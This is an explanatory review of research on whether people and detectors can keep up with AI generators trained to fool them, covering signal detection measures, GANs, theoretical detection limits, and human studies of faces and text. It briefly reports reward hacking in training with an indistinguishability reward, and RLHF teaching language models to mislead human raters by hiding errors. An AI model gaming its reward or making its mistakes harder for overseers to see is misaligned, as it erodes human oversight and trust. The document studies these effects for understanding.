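# Can People Keep Up With AI Generators Trained to Fool Them?

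## What it means for a judge to keep up

Generative AI models, or generators, produce text, images, audio and video that people often mistake for the work of other people. A judge is anyone who examines a generator's output. Judges rely on tells, which are perceptible features that are more common in generated output than in human output, such as a malformed hand in a picture or a stock phrase in an essay. But developers keep releasing new generators, and they train some of them on people's judgments, so a flaw that people have learned to spot may be missing from the next version. An adaptive generator is one that changes in response to judgments about its output. The question is whether human discernment, the ability to sort items correctly by examining the items themselves, lasts as generators adapt.

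People may keep up by learning the signs of a fake through exposure and instruction. Kamali, Gerstner and colleagues (2026) gave 32 US government analysts a 30-minute lesson on the flaws of AI-generated images, and the analysts' accuracy rose by 9 percentage points from a baseline of 72% (*Generative AI Literacy Training Improves Intelligence Analysts' Discrimination*). *When fakes feel real*, a study of how younger and older adults perceive deepfake faces, cites similar training results as a sign that people's tendency to mistake fake faces for real ones is at least partly reversible.

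The opposing answer is that human judgment becomes less reliable once generators are trained on it. Training can remove the cues people use to spot fakes and add features that lead them to accept an answer, whether or not it is right. In the extreme case, where generated output has exactly the same distribution as human work, no judge can beat chance. Ramos (2026), in *Is it Cake or is it AI?*, reviewed 30 studies from 2025 and 2026, found that accuracy mostly clustered around chance, and suggested that human skill has not kept pace with the realism of generated content. This fits the pessimistic answer but doesn't establish it, since ordinary progress in generators would produce the same pattern even without training on human judgments.

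Fraud and propaganda depend on fooling people. The FBI's crime report for 2025, the first to detail losses from AI-related scams, listed 22,364 complaints and $893 million in losses, according to KTVU's *FBI report adds AI-enabled scams for the first time* (2026). Smaller deceptions can also be disruptive. In December 2025, as Kamali and colleagues recount, a generated picture of a damaged bridge in Lancaster, England, led Network Rail to halt trains until inspectors had checked the real bridge. AI developers have a separate reason to care, because they use human approval both to train their models and to check them. If training makes people worse at seeing mistakes, that check becomes less reliable.

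### Two tasks

A judge may have to decide where something came from, such as whether a person wrote it or a camera took it, or whether its content is correct, such as whether a program works or a passage supports an answer. A reader who knows that a chatbot wrote an answer can still miss the error in it, and a student's own essay can be wrong throughout. Signs that something was generated help a judge identify its origin but may not help at all in judging correctness, which takes knowledge of the subject, time, or some way of testing the claim.

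The tasks belong together because in both, a person sorts items into two categories and a developer can train a generator on the person's verdicts.

### Four things to train a generator on

The simplest training signal is a set of human-made examples. The model learns to imitate them, and training doesn't use anyone's judgment of its output. Tells remain wherever the imitation falls short. Fine-tuning, the further training of an existing model, often works this way with a narrower set of examples, such as posts from a single forum.

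Preference training uses a different signal, human preference. People typically see two outputs for the same prompt and pick the better one. Asking a person about every output would cost too much, so developers train a second model, the reward model, to predict what people would pick. They then adjust the generator until its outputs score highly with the reward model. The best-known form is reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). A reward model learns the raters' weaknesses as well as their preferences. *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF* (Wen, Zhong and colleagues, 2024) lists some of these weaknesses: people overlook subtle errors and approve flawed answers that are assertive, flattering or long.

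Text can also be well liked without passing for a person's. In *Learning User Simulators with Turing Rewards*, Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) asked large general-purpose models, including OpenAI's GPT-5, to write as ordinary users of a chatbot or Reddit. The models tended to produce wordy, heavily hedged replies that read like an assistant's. Preference training may well introduce its own signs that a machine wrote the text.

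Raters who approve answers for correctness judge only whether an answer is correct, not whether they like it. Wen and colleagues trained one of their reward models on people's evaluations of answers and the arguments given for them. They distinguish whether an answer is correct, whether a person with limited time rates it as correct, and what score the reward model gives it. Training raises the reward model's score directly and affects the other two only indirectly. Experiments in 2024 and 2025 found that this kind of training can make mistakes harder for people to see.

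The last signal is success at passing for human. An indistinguishability reward pays the generator when a judge cannot tell its output from a person's. In the version that Wang and colleagues built, a language model serves as the judge. It reads a user's earlier messages and two replies, one real and one generated, and gives a score s from 1 (the real reply looks more human) to 7 (the generated one does). The reward is

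r = (min(s, 5) − 1) / 6

so a toss-up, s = 4, earns 0.5, and every score from 5 upward earns the same 0.67. The cap is there because early runs had produced replies that the judge found more human than the real ones, a case of reward hacking, in which a model collects reward without doing what its developers wanted. *Echo-N1* (2025) describes a blunter reward, paid whenever a judge thinks a text more likely human than machine-made, and reports severe reward hacking too. The target need not even be a person: in *Uncovering the Turing Test's Latent Signal* (2026), a weaker model learns to pass for a stronger one.

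These rewards come from automatic judges. A generator that fools an automatic judge may not fool people, and only a test with people can show whether it does.

### Measuring discernment

Suppose a judge sees items one at a time and calls each one real or generated. Two numbers fully describe the judge's performance. The true positive rate is the share of generated items the judge calls generated, and the false positive rate is the share of real items the judge calls generated.

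Stanislaw and Todorov (1999), in *Calculation of signal detection theory measures*, set out the usual way of reading this pair of numbers. Each item gives the judge some impression of artificiality. Generated items give a stronger impression on average, but the two ranges overlap. The judge says "generated" whenever the impression passes a cut-off, called the criterion. Sensitivity, written d′ ("d-prime"), is the distance between the two average impressions, counted in standard deviations:

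d′ = z(true positive rate) − z(false positive rate)

Here z converts a proportion into a position on the normal curve, so z(50%) is 0, z(90%) is 1.28 and z(10%) is −1.28. A judge who catches 90% of generated items and wrongly flags 10% of real ones has a d′ of 1.28 + 1.28, or about 2.56. A judge who cannot tell generated items from real ones at all has a d′ of 0.

Negative d′ values also occur. In *Training human super-recognizers’ detection and discrimination of AI-generated faces*, people with an exceptional ability to recognize faces, tested without training, caught 41% of synthetic faces. Their average d′ was 0.02, which means they called real faces synthetic about as often. Ordinary participants averaged close to −0.5, which means synthetic faces looked more real to them than real faces did.

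Suppose the judge who catches 90% of fakes and wrongly flags 10% of real items reads some alarming articles about deepfakes. The judge gets no better at telling the two apart, so d′ stays at 2.56, but lowers the criterion and starts flagging 30% of real items. The true positive rate rises from 90% to 98%. On an even mix of real and generated items, overall accuracy falls from 90% to 84%, although counting only the fakes caught would show an improvement.

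Real tests show a similar pattern. *Frontier vision-language models have overtaken young adults at detecting AI-generated portraits* (2026) compares people with AI models as judges. The people correctly identified 85.7% of real photographs and 84.7% of generated portraits. Claude Opus 4.8, a model from Anthropic, caught 96.2% of the generated portraits but also labeled 68.2% of the real photographs as fake. Those rates give a d′ of roughly 2.1 for the people and 1.3 for the model. The best models in the comparison reached 3.4. Teaching people to spot fakes can also shift their criterion. Bad News is a game meant to teach players to recognize fake news. According to *Re-examining the bad news game*, players do not typically get better at separating true headlines from false ones, and a pooled analysis of earlier studies found them more willing to call headlines fake.

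Stanislaw and Todorov explain that d′ is unaffected by the judge's bias only if both sets of impressions are normally distributed with the same spread, and the assumption of equal spread is often doubtful. A small difference in d′ between two judges with very different biases therefore calls for some caution.

Forced-choice tests keep the judge's criterion from affecting the score. The judge sees a real item and a generated one side by side and must say which is which, so a general tendency to answer "fake" doesn't help. Chance level, the score expected from guessing, is one divided by the number of alternatives, or 50% for a pair. Under the assumptions above, a judge with a d′ of 2.56 should get about 96% of pairs right.

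Wang and colleagues used this design to compare training signals, asking 360 people which of two replies a real user had written. On Reddit threads, people picked the generated reply 41% of the time when the generator had learned only from human examples, and 50% of the time, which is chance, after training with the indistinguishability reward. In chatbot conversations the figure rose from 49% to 57%, so people mistook the generated reply for the real one more often than not. On Reddit, though, a generator rewarded for matching the content of the real reply did just as well, at 52%.

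The same arithmetic works for the second task, but the vocabulary can mislead. In studies of correctness, the false positive rate usually means the share of wrong answers that people accept as right, so a high rate indicates trust, whereas in studies of origin it indicates suspicion. *Measuring the Human Contribution When AI Is Allowed* (2026) applies signal detection to people checking AI-assisted work. It treats over-reliance as a criterion that is too lenient and reflexive suspicion as one that is too strict. It counts changing a true statement as an error, as well as missing a false one.

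### When generated items are rare

Sensitivity and criterion describe the judge, but how far anyone should believe the judge's verdicts also depends on the base rate, the share of items that are generated. Suppose the judge who flags 90% of generated items and 10% of real ones sees 1,000 items, of which 50 (5%) are generated. The judge flags 45 of the generated items and 95 of the 950 real ones, so only about 32% of the 140 flagged items are generated. For the more suspicious judge, who flags 98% of generated items and 30% of real ones, that share is about 15%.

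Five percent is within the range of published estimates. *Machines in the Crowd?* (2025) cites estimates of over 5% for new English Wikipedia articles and around 2.5% for Reddit posts up to mid-2024. *AI use in American newspapers is widespread, uneven, and rarely disclosed* (2025) puts the share of partly or fully generated articles at about 9%. *The uneven rise of AI-generated web content* (Visokay, Pan and colleagues, 2026) estimates that about 24% of all crawlable web pages contained AI-generated or AI-edited text in August 2026, though only 11.6% did on the most central sites. Our judge's accusations would be right 74% of the time at a base rate of 24%, but only 19% of the time at 2.5%.

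Detectors, the software that labels items as human-made or generated, have the same problem. *AI detectors are poor western blot classifiers* examines the case of journal editors screening western blots, which are lab images that show proteins. If one blot in 200 were fake, about 1% of the images that the best of three detectors flagged would be fake.

Experiments rarely resemble these conditions, because researchers tend to show real and generated items in equal numbers. It is unclear how much this distorts the results. In one experiment in *Human detection of political speech deepfakes across transcripts, audio, and video*, some participants saw 4 fabricated speeches out of 20 and others saw 16, with no significant effect on overall accuracy. Work on visual search gives more reason for concern. *Effects of prevalence and feedback in the identification of blast cells* notes that people typically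 say "yes" less readily when targets are rare, but sometimes say it more readily, and that feedback on their answers can affect which happens. People may therefore use a different criterion at home from the one measured in the laboratory.

### What would count as keeping up

Evidence that a judge is keeping up has to show that sensitivity holds, or recovers, after the generator has adapted. A high score against today's generator does not show this, and neither does a rise in the number of fakes caught. Showing it takes at least two measurements of the same task, one before the generator has trained on judgments of its output and one after. If sensitivity drops between them, a third measurement is needed after people have practiced with the new output.

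Most research on teaching people consists of fixed-generator studies, in which people learn and are tested on a generator that does not change in response. The analysts' lesson is an example. Kamali and colleagues swapped the image sets between groups, so that each set was used for testing both before and after the lesson. Sensitivity rose by 0.36 and the criterion barely moved, so the analysts got better at telling real images from generated ones rather than just more suspicious. But the pictures came from an existing collection, and nobody retrained an image generator on the analysts' answers.

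Comparing results across generations of models is a closer test of whether judges keep up. *Beyond pass or fail* (2026) applies signal detection to text from GPT-4 and GPT-5, and finds that both human and AI interrogators stayed above chance, though their sensitivity differed markedly between the two generations. Such a comparison can show whether people are falling behind but not why, because a new model differs from its predecessor in size, data and much else besides what it learned from human judgments.

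The study by Wang and colleagues isolates the effect of the training signal, since its generators shared a starting point and differed in what the researchers rewarded. The participants had no practice on the adapted generator's output before judging it, so the result can show that they lost their edge, but not whether they could have regained it.

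## 2014 to 2023: generators trained against an automatic judge

The first judges that developers trained generators to fool were software. In *Generative Adversarial Nets*, Goodfellow, Pouget-Abadie and colleagues (2014) set two neural networks against each other, one producing imitations of real data and the other trying to tell the imitations from the real thing. This design is known as a generative adversarial network, or GAN. They compared the two networks to counterfeiters and police, who push each other to improve until nobody can tell the fake money from the genuine. They also proved that, if everything goes well, the contest ends with the judge guessing.

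### How the contest works

The generator, G, turns a list of random numbers z into an item such as an image, written G(z). The judge, D, usually called the discriminator, takes any item x and returns D(x), its estimate of the probability that x is real. The computer draws a batch of real items and a batch of generated ones, then adjusts the judge so that its estimates rise on the real items and fall on the generated ones. Next it holds the judge fixed, generates a new batch and adjusts the generator so that the judge's estimates rise. Because the judge is a neural network, the computer can calculate how a small change to each pixel would change the judge's estimate, and from that work back to which way to adjust each of the generator's parameters. The cycle then repeats, with the judge trained on the new output.

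A single formula covers both steps:

min_G max_D V(D, G) = E[log D(x)] + E[log(1 − D(G(z)))]

E is an average over real items in the first term and generated items in the second. The total is high when the judge gives real items probabilities near 1 and generated items near 0. Training the judge raises the total, and training the generator lowers it.

Now suppose the generator stands still while the judge learns everything there is to learn. Write p_data(x) for how common an item is among real data and p_gen(x) for how common it is among the generator's output. The judge's answer for that item contributes p_data(x) log D(x) + p_gen(x) log(1 − D(x)) to the total, and this is largest when

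D*(x) = p_data(x) / (p_data(x) + p_gen(x))

The best possible judge rates each image by how common it is among real photographs relative to generated ones. If an image is three times as common among real photographs, the judge outputs 3/4. Substituting this judge into the formula gives −log 4 plus a term that measures the gap between the two distributions and is zero only when they are identical. The generator therefore does best when p_data and p_gen are equal for every item. The judge then outputs 1/2 everywhere, and more training can't improve it because there is no difference left to find.

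### What happened in practice

The proof assumes that the judge is optimal at every step and that the generator's distribution can change freely. Real networks satisfy neither condition. Fully retraining the judge after every change to the generator would have taken too much computation, so Goodfellow and colleagues gave each network one small adjustment in turn, and one could improve faster than the other. A judge that gets far ahead rejects every generated output with near certainty, which gives the generator almost no information about how to improve. A generator that gets ahead may collapse onto a few outputs that the current judge accepts. The *NIPS 2016 Tutorial* (2017) describes this version of the game as interesting mostly because it is easy to analyze, and notes that the convergence result requires updating the two players directly as functions, not through the parameters of a network.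 Engineers have since found many ways to make training more stable, such as giving the judge extra steps. *Mathematical Programming in Machine Learning and Artificial Intelligence* (2026) classes these as practical methods that do not solve the game exactly.

A generator leaves detectable traces in its images if training stops before it can fully fool its judge. In *CNN-generated images are surprisingly easy to spot... for now* (2019), Wang, Zhang and colleagues (not the group that built the indistinguishability reward for chatbot users) trained a detector on 720,000 images, half real and half from a single GAN called ProGAN. They then tested it on ten other image generators. With some blurring and compression added to the training images, the detector separated real from generated images well for most of these generators. On StyleGAN2, which was released after their main experiments, it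 scored 99.1% on a ranking measure where chance is 50%.

The detector also worked on generators trained without an adversarial judge, which suggests that the traces came from building blocks the networks shared. Many of the generated images had faint repeating patterns in their frequency spectra. For most generators, the detector's scores were only weakly related to how good an image looked, so it was probably relying on low-level artifacts that people would not notice.

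It was less clear how well such detectors would work outside the laboratory. Hulzebosch, Ibrahimi and Worring (2020), in *Detecting CNN-Generated Facial Images in Real-World Scenarios*, tested detectors on unfamiliar generators, unfamiliar data and processed images, and concluded that they were not yet robust enough for real use. Wang and colleagues also warned that if someone trained a GAN to the point where the generator wins, which nobody had yet done, generated images could suddenly become impossible to tell from real ones.

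### A limit on every judge

Generators stop short of a perfect match, so it helps to know how well a judge can do against a near miss. The answer depends on the total variation distance, or TV, a number from 0 to 1 for how far apart two distributions are. It equals the largest gap between true positive rate and false positive rate that any judge giving yes-or-no verdicts could achieve. With equal numbers of real and generated items,

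accuracy = ½ × true positive rate + ½ × (1 − false positive rate) = ½ + ½ × (true positive rate − false positive rate)

so no judge can beat ½ + TV/2. The judge that reaches this limit calls an item generated whenever p_gen(x) is larger than p_data(x), which is to say whenever D*(x) falls below 1/2. *The Perception-Distortion Tradeoff* (2017) applies the same formula to the real-or-fake questionnaires that researchers give to human viewers.

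Sadasivan, Kumar and colleagues (2023), in *Can AI-Generated Text be Reliably Detected?*, derived a related limit for judges that give each item a score. Sliding the criterion along the scores, from strict to lenient, traces a curve of true positive rate against false positive rate. The area under that curve, the AUROC, is 0.5 for guesswork and 1 for perfect separation. It is also the chance that a randomly chosen generated item gets a higher score than a randomly chosen real one, which makes it the expected result of a forced-choice test with pairs. Since the true positive rate can never exceed the false positive rate by more than TV, the curve has a ceiling, and the area under the ceiling gives

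AUROC ≤ ½ + TV − TV²/2

If the total variation distance (TV) is 0.1, the best accuracy on single items is 55%, and the AUROC is at most 0.5 + 0.1 − 0.005 = 0.595. Even the best possible judge would do only slightly better than chance. At TV = 0.2, the AUROC is at most 0.68. Someone accusing students of plagiarism needs a much more reliable judge. Sadasivan and colleagues note that catching 90% of generated essays while wrongly flagging only 1% of honest ones requires a TV of at least 0.89.

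These formulas don't give the distance for any actual model, and nobody can measure it directly because the number of possible texts is astronomically large. Sadasivan and colleagues assumed that better models would come closer to human text, and offered two pieces of evidence. In an artificial language simple enough for exact calculation, larger networks matched the language more closely. They also sorted the vocabulary of GPT-2, an early OpenAI language model, into five groups and compared sequences of groups instead of words. The estimated distance from human text was smaller for larger versions of the model. But replacing words with five labels discards nearly all the information in a text, so the true distances could be much larger and might not shrink in the same way. Their assumption also concerns models that imitate human text, whereas preference training aims at what people like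 and can move a model away from how people write.

The limit is still influential. *Beyond Detection* (Marina, Panchenko and Konovalov, 2026) cites it in discussing why perfect detection of AI writing is impossible. The limit supports that conclusion only for models whose writing is close to human writing, and only for a judge who sees a single item.

### Many items from one source

Chakraborty, Bedi and colleagues (2023), in *On the Possibilities of AI-Generated Text Detection*, replied that a judge often has more than one item to examine. Someone checking whether a social media account is a bot, for example, can read hundreds of its posts. Small differences add up across items, so unless the two distributions are identical, the distance between collections of items approaches 1 as the collections grow.

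Suppose a judge is right 55% of the time on real and generated posts alike, examines 101 posts from one account, and goes with the majority of the verdicts. If the errors are independent, the judge gets about 55.6 verdicts right on average, with a standard deviation of 5, and needs 51 for a correct majority. The majority is correct about 84% of the time, and more than 99% of the time with 1,001 posts. The number of posts needed rises steeply as the generator improves. Chakraborty and colleagues calculate that it grows with 1/TV², where TV is the total variation distance between the distributions of real and generated text, so halving that distance quadruples the number of posts needed.

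Sometimes a judge needs far fewer posts. Suppose one in ten of a generator's posts contains an error no person would make, and the rest are flawless. The generator's distance from human writing is also 0.1, but a judge who knows the error needs to see it only once, and thirty posts will contain at least one instance about 96% of the time. A majority vote would be a mistake here, because most of the posts look human.

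In experiments, Chakraborty and colleagues also found that the AUROC of several existing detectors rose from around 0.5 to 0.9 as the passages got longer. A simple classifier's AUROC rose from 0.73 with one passage to 0.97 with two from the same source. The 0.97 is surprisingly high, because under the assumptions behind d′, a second independent passage should raise 0.73 only to about 0.81. Something else about the setup probably helped.

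The reply is mathematically sound, and the survey *Towards Possibilities & Impossibilities of AI-generated Text Detection* (2023) presents it alongside the impossibility result as a way to make detection possible again. Whether it helps depends on the case. A teacher may have only one essay, and a railway controller only one picture of a broken bridge. An account can mix its owner's posts with generated ones. Wang and colleagues noted that a forger needs only one convincing image and can pick the one that gets past a detector, which means the item the judge sees isn't a random sample of the generator's work.

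Lack of independence is a bigger problem when the judge is a person. Chakraborty and colleagues show that related passages carry less information than independent ones, so the judge needs more of them. A person's errors are also related, because someone who trusts a false tell will misjudge many posts for the same reason. Pooling judgments can even reduce accuracy. If a judge is right only 45% of the time on each post, a majority vote over 101 posts will be right about 16% of the time.

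### What people do not notice

The limits described so far apply to a judge who can use all the information in an item, but people use much less. They don't compute a photograph's frequency spectrum when they look at it, or count how often each word appears in an essay when they read it.

Let f(x) stand for the features of an item that a given person perceives. Any rule for sorting items by f(x) is also a rule for sorting them by x, so a judge with access to the whole item can copy whatever the person does, and perhaps do better. It follows that

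TV between real and generated f(x) ≤ TV between real and generated x

By the data processing inequality, discarding information can't move two distributions further apart. A generator that aims only to fool people therefore has to match only the distribution of what people notice, and it can leave many other differences in place.

Suppose every image from a generator contains an invisible grid pattern that real photographs never have. Suppose also that hands look malformed in 20% of its images and, because of odd poses, in 2% of real photographs. Software that checks for the grid is always right. For a person who looks only at hands, the distance between generated and real images is 0.18, which limits accuracy to at most 59%. If the developer reduces the rate of malformed hands to 2%, that person can do no better than guess, while the software still identifies every image correctly.

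Something similar happened with text. A language model gives a probability to every possible next word, and developers choose how to draw from those probabilities. Unrestricted drawing sometimes produces a bizarre word that readers notice. Restricting the choice to likely words avoids this but makes the text statistically too predictable. *Automatic Detection of Generated Text is Easiest when Humans are Fooled* (Ippolito, Callison-Burch and colleagues, 2019) compared three ways of drawing words from GPT-2. The human judges were university students who had gone through ten examples together, and the automatic detector was a language model fine-tuned for the task.

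| How the next word was drawn | Students' accuracy | Detector's accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| From all words | 71% | 79% |
| From the likeliest words that together hold 96% of the probability | 77% | 81% |
| From the 40 likeliest words | 64% | 88% |

Software most easily detected text made with the method that people found hardest to detect. The model had only 40 words to choose from at each step, so it drew up to 80% of its text from its 500 most common words. Human writers needed at least 1,100 words to cover the same share.

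*Unifying Human and Statistical Evaluation for Natural Language Generation* (Hashimoto, Zhang and Liang, 2019) measured how well a simple classifier could separate human-written sentences from generated ones using crowdworkers' ratings of how typical each sentence was. For news headlines from a model set to favor likely words, the classifier was about 54% accurate with the ratings alone and 87% accurate when it also used the probability the model had assigned to each headline. With the model's ordinary settings, the figures were 71% and about 74%. Favoring likely words made the headlines seem more human to raters but easier to detect for anyone with access to the model. This was partly because the model produced a narrower range of headlines, and a person who sees headlines one at a time can't tell which ones are missing.

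No one trained these text generators on human verdicts, but researchers preferred settings whose output read well, and that was enough to shift the remaining flaws to places where readers don't look. A developer can also cause this effect deliberately by adding a watermark, a hidden statistical pattern in word choice that makes a model's output statistically very different from human text without readers noticing.

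The inequality compares a person with an ideal judge who sees everything. Real software misses things too, so a particular program won't necessarily beat a particular person. Ippolito and colleagues describe detectors as good at spotting statistical oddities but weak at understanding meaning, while people readily notice contradictions. Their detectors also did poorly on text sampled with a method they had not been trained on. People can also learn to look at new features.

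### Bringing people in

In *HYPE*, Zhou, Gordon and colleagues (2019) introduced a standard test of how realistic generated images look to people. To qualify as judges, crowdworkers had to classify at least 65% of both real and fake images correctly. One version of the test flashed images for between a tenth of a second and a full second, with less time after correct answers and more after mistakes, to find the shortest exposure at which a person could still tell real from fake. The cheaper version had no time limit. Each worker saw 50 real and 50 generated images, and the score was the share they got wrong. A score of 50% means that people do no better than guessing, and a higher score means that generated images look more real than real ones.

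The best generator, StyleGAN, scored 50.7% on faces only 64 pixels wide. On large, detailed faces it managed 27.6%. The two sets came from different photographs and separately trained networks, but the gap is what one would expect if small images hide tells. Objects were harder to fake than faces, and a generator called BigGAN fooled people with only about 9% of its French horns. (Human accuracy on GAN faces became a research topic of its own after 2019.)

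The most direct evidence on whether people keep up comes from one of the smaller experiments, in which Zhou and colleagues tested people on images from StyleGAN at three points during its training. People's error rate rose from 29.5% to 45.9% and then 50.3%. The network wasn't trained on human answers, but training against an automatic judge was enough to remove the tells that people had been using. The participants had no chance to practice on the later images, though. However, across the six face generators the team tested, the most widely used automatic measure of image quality had essentially no correlation with human error rates.

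Testing a finished generator this way took 30 people 10 minutes each and cost about $60, or 2 cents per judgment. The timed version cost about $360. These sums are modest for a test, but training needs new judgments for every batch. At the first test's rate, having people judge a million images would cost around $20,000 and take nearly 1,700 hours of work, and training would have to pause for their answers before each step.

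People also can't calculate which way each pixel should move, which is what makes a software judge so useful. *HumanGAN* (Fujii, Saito and colleagues, 2019) used people's comparisons to estimate a direction instead. A computer made two versions of a generated sound, one by adding a small random change and the other by subtracting it. Crowdworkers listened to both and rated which was more natural, which indicated whether adding or subtracting the change was more likely to improve the sound. Averaging several random changes, weighted by the answers, showed roughly how to adjust the generator.

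The method worked on a very small problem. The sounds were one-second versions of the Japanese vowel "a", and the generator controlled just two numbers describing each one. Over four rounds of training, its output moved toward sounds that listeners found more natural, and the improvement held for new sounds not used in training. Fujii and colleagues also found that listeners accepted a wider range of sounds as human than real speakers had produced, so a generator trained on people's approval doesn't have to copy reality. It can produce anything people will accept, even just a handful of safe outputs, and Fujii and colleagues list that kind of collapse among the method's weaknesses. They asked listeners about naturalness but didn't test whether they could pick out the generated voice. A follow-up, *HumanACGAN* (2021), added ratings of whether each sound was an acceptable example of the intended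 speech sound.

The crowd had to make one comparison for each random change to each sound in each round. With 4 rounds, 100 sounds and 5 changes, that came to 2,000 comparisons to adjust two numbers per sound. A 64 × 64 color image contains 12,288 numbers, and changing them all randomly gives a much noisier estimate of how to improve the image, so the crowd would have to make far more comparisons. Fujii and colleagues kept the generator, the data and the number of sounds small because of the money and time required, and left scaling up to future work. Developers who wanted human judgment at scale trained models to predict it, and later generators learned from detectors and language models acting as judges.

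## 2019 to 2023: untrained people fall to chance and their cues mislead them

In 2019, untrained people could recognize generated text and faces somewhat more often than not, but by 2023 they did no better than guessing. Nobody had trained the generators in these studies on human verdicts, so the decline mostly reflects ordinary progress in generators. Researchers also found that many of the cues people trusted either had nothing to do with whether an item was generated or led them to the wrong answer. One team then used those cues to select generated texts that people would believe a human wrote.

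### Text

*All That's 'Human' Is Not Gold* (Clark, August and colleagues, 2021) compared GPT-2 with its much larger successor, GPT-3. Both models wrote stories, local news articles and recipes, which the researchers cut off shortly after 100 words and mixed with human-written texts of the same kinds. Each of 780 crowdworkers rated five texts on a four-point scale from definitely human to definitely machine. Workers who saw GPT-2's texts were right 57.9% of the time, and those who saw GPT-3's were right 49.9%. The drop was largest for stories, from 62% to 48%. Workers were about as confident with GPT-3 as with GPT-2, and still chose one of the two "definitely" answers about half the time.

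Accuracy also depends on who is judging and how. The students who judged GPT-2's text in 2019 had practiced a little first and did better, but Clark and colleagues warn against comparing such results directly with theirs. Their own two figures come from the same test, so the drop between them is better evidence of how a stronger model affects untrained readers' accuracy.

Workers in the GPT-3 groups answered "human" about two-thirds of the time, although people had written only half of the texts. The researchers sorted 150 of their explanations and found nearly twice as many comments about form, such as spelling and tone, as about content, but GPT-3's texts rarely had problems with form. Workers also drew opposite conclusions from the same feature, such as grammatical errors, which some took as a sign of a machine and others as a sign of a person.

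Clark and colleagues then gave 1,170 new workers one of three short lessons. Telling people to look for repetition and factual errors, and not to rely on grammar or style, brought accuracy to 52%. Showing them three pairs of human and generated texts brought it to 53%. Giving them three practice texts, each followed by the answer and an explanation, brought it to 55%. Only the last gain was statistically significant, and it was not significant within any single kind of text.

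Practice does seem to have made people better at telling generated text from human text. The published averages imply that after the practice texts, people caught about 50% of generated texts, up from 36%, while they wrongly flagged about 39% of human texts, up from 36%. This raised d′, a measure of discernment, from roughly 0 to 0.3. Comments about content also doubled, to half of the total. Still, after a few minutes of practice, people were wrong almost half the time.

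### Faces

In 2019, Zhou's team found that people misjudged 27.6% of large, detailed faces in a test of StyleGAN. People did much worse with its successor, StyleGAN2. In *AI-synthesized faces are indistinguishable from real faces and more trustworthy*, Nightingale and Farid (2022) showed 315 people 128 faces each, drawn from 400 real faces and 400 generated ones matched to them in age, race, gender and overall appearance. People were right 48.2% of the time. Another 219 people, who learned about common flaws in generated faces beforehand and found out after each answer whether they were right, reached 59.0%.

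Better generators account for only part of the change since 2019. Zhou's judges had to pass a qualifying test, and the researchers behind the later set of faces removed generated ones with obvious flaws. Forgers presumably do the same, so this screening makes the test more realistic, but it is also a mild form of selection by human judgment.

Another 223 people rated how trustworthy the faces looked and scored the generated ones 7.7% higher on average than the real ones, according to Lancaster University's *AI generated faces are MORE trustworthy than real faces*. Smiling faces tend to look more trustworthy, but fewer of the generated faces were smiling, so smiles can't explain the result.

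Overall accuracy was 48.2%, but the results for White faces differed greatly from those for other faces. Miller, Steward and colleagues (2023) reanalyzed the data in *AI Hyperrealism* and found that people had judged 69.5% of the generated White faces to be human, but only 52.2% of the real ones. For all other faces, the two figures were almost equal, at 50.5% and 51.3%. About 69% of StyleGAN2's training faces were White, and Miller and colleagues suggest that this made its White faces especially average and therefore especially convincing.

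Miller and colleagues repeated the test on the White faces with 124 White Americans, who judged 65.9% of the generated faces and 51.1% of the real ones to be human. The paper calls this effect hyperrealism. Accuracy was about 43%, below the 50% expected by chance, and the average d′ was −0.49. The people who made the most mistakes on generated faces tended to be the most confident about them.

To find out what had misled the participants, Miller and colleagues asked 610 other people to rate the faces on 14 attributes, without telling them that any were generated. The participants were more likely to judge a face human if it looked well proportioned, familiar and hard to remember, but the generated faces had more of these qualities than the real ones. Participants were right to suspect that attractive and symmetrical faces were generated, but this didn't make up for their other errors. They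 didn't use a face's distinctiveness, although the generated faces were less distinctive.

A simple classifier that used only the average ratings identified 94% of the faces correctly, so the generator had not matched everything that people can perceive. That figure overstates what one viewer could do, though, because each face's ratings came from about 300 people and the classifier learned from labeled examples. In *Training humans to detect AI-generated faces*, Dawel, George and colleagues have since nearly doubled people's accuracy by directing their attention to impressions like the ones rated, though so far only on StyleGAN faces.

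Hyperrealism doesn't extend to every generator. *Human detection of AI-generated faces and voices is not domain-general* (Ivory, McGettigan and colleagues, 2026) used faces from Adobe Firefly, a diffusion model, which makes images by gradually removing noise. After a few labeled examples, 172 people classified 65.5% of the faces correctly. They judged about 74% of the real faces and 43% of the generated ones to be real. They also saw the real faces as slightly more average, the reverse of what Miller and colleagues had found. Hyperrealism has persisted in the StyleGAN family. In the study of super-recognizers, ordinary participants without training caught only 31% of StyleGAN3 faces, according to the University of Leeds' *Learning to spot AI generated faces*.

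### How people judged online profiles

*Human heuristics for AI-generated language are flawed* (Jakesch, Hancock and Naaman, 2023; preprint 2022) is the most thorough study of misleading cues in text. In six experiments, about 4,600 people judged short self-descriptions of the kind found in online profiles. Three main experiments measured accuracy and the cues people used, and three validation experiments tested whether a generator could exploit those cues.

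The human-written profiles came from Airbnb hosts, users of the dating site OkCupid and freelancers on Guru.com. Jakesch and colleagues fine-tuned GPT-2 on the Airbnb profiles and GPT-3 on the others, then had the models write new ones. The Airbnb profiles were 30 to 60 words long and the others 60 to 90. Each participant judged 12 or 16 profiles, half of them written by AI.

Accuracy in the main experiments was between 50% and 52%. Half of the participants judging dating profiles could earn an extra $3, more than double their basic pay, by getting at least 9 out of 12 right, and they scored 51.6%. Half of those judging freelancers' profiles learned after every answer whether they were right, and they scored 51.2%. Technical knowledge made no difference either.

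People still agreed with one another slightly but reliably more often than chance, so they must have shared some cues, and their low accuracy meant that those cues weren't working. Participants said they looked for personal details, family life, warmth and good or bad grammar. Because people can be wrong about their own reasons, Jakesch and colleagues also measured about 180 features of the texts and narrowed them down to 15. Software computed most of these, and 1,300 other crowdworkers marked texts that seemed nonsensical, repetitive or ungrammatical. The researchers then used one statistical model to relate the features to people's suspicions and another to relate them to the true source.

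| When a profile had more of this | Odds that people suspected AI | Odds that AI had written it |
|---|---|---|
| Nonsensical content | up 11% | up 23% |
| Repetition | up 8% | up 47% |
| Conversational words | down 5% | down 10% |
| Grammatical problems | up 5% | down 15% |
| Rare word pairs | up 4% | down 33% |
| Long words | up 3% | down 22% |
| Contractions | down 5% | up 13% |
| First-person pronouns | down 8% | no clear change |
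| Words about family | down 9% | no clear change |
| Focus on the past | down 6% | no clear change |
| Total words | down 10% | no clear change |

People read the first three cues correctly, though they gave repetition much too little weight. They read the next four backwards. For example, bad grammar made them suspect a machine, although it was more common in human writing. The last four influenced their judgments but didn't clearly indicate whether a person or a machine had written the text.

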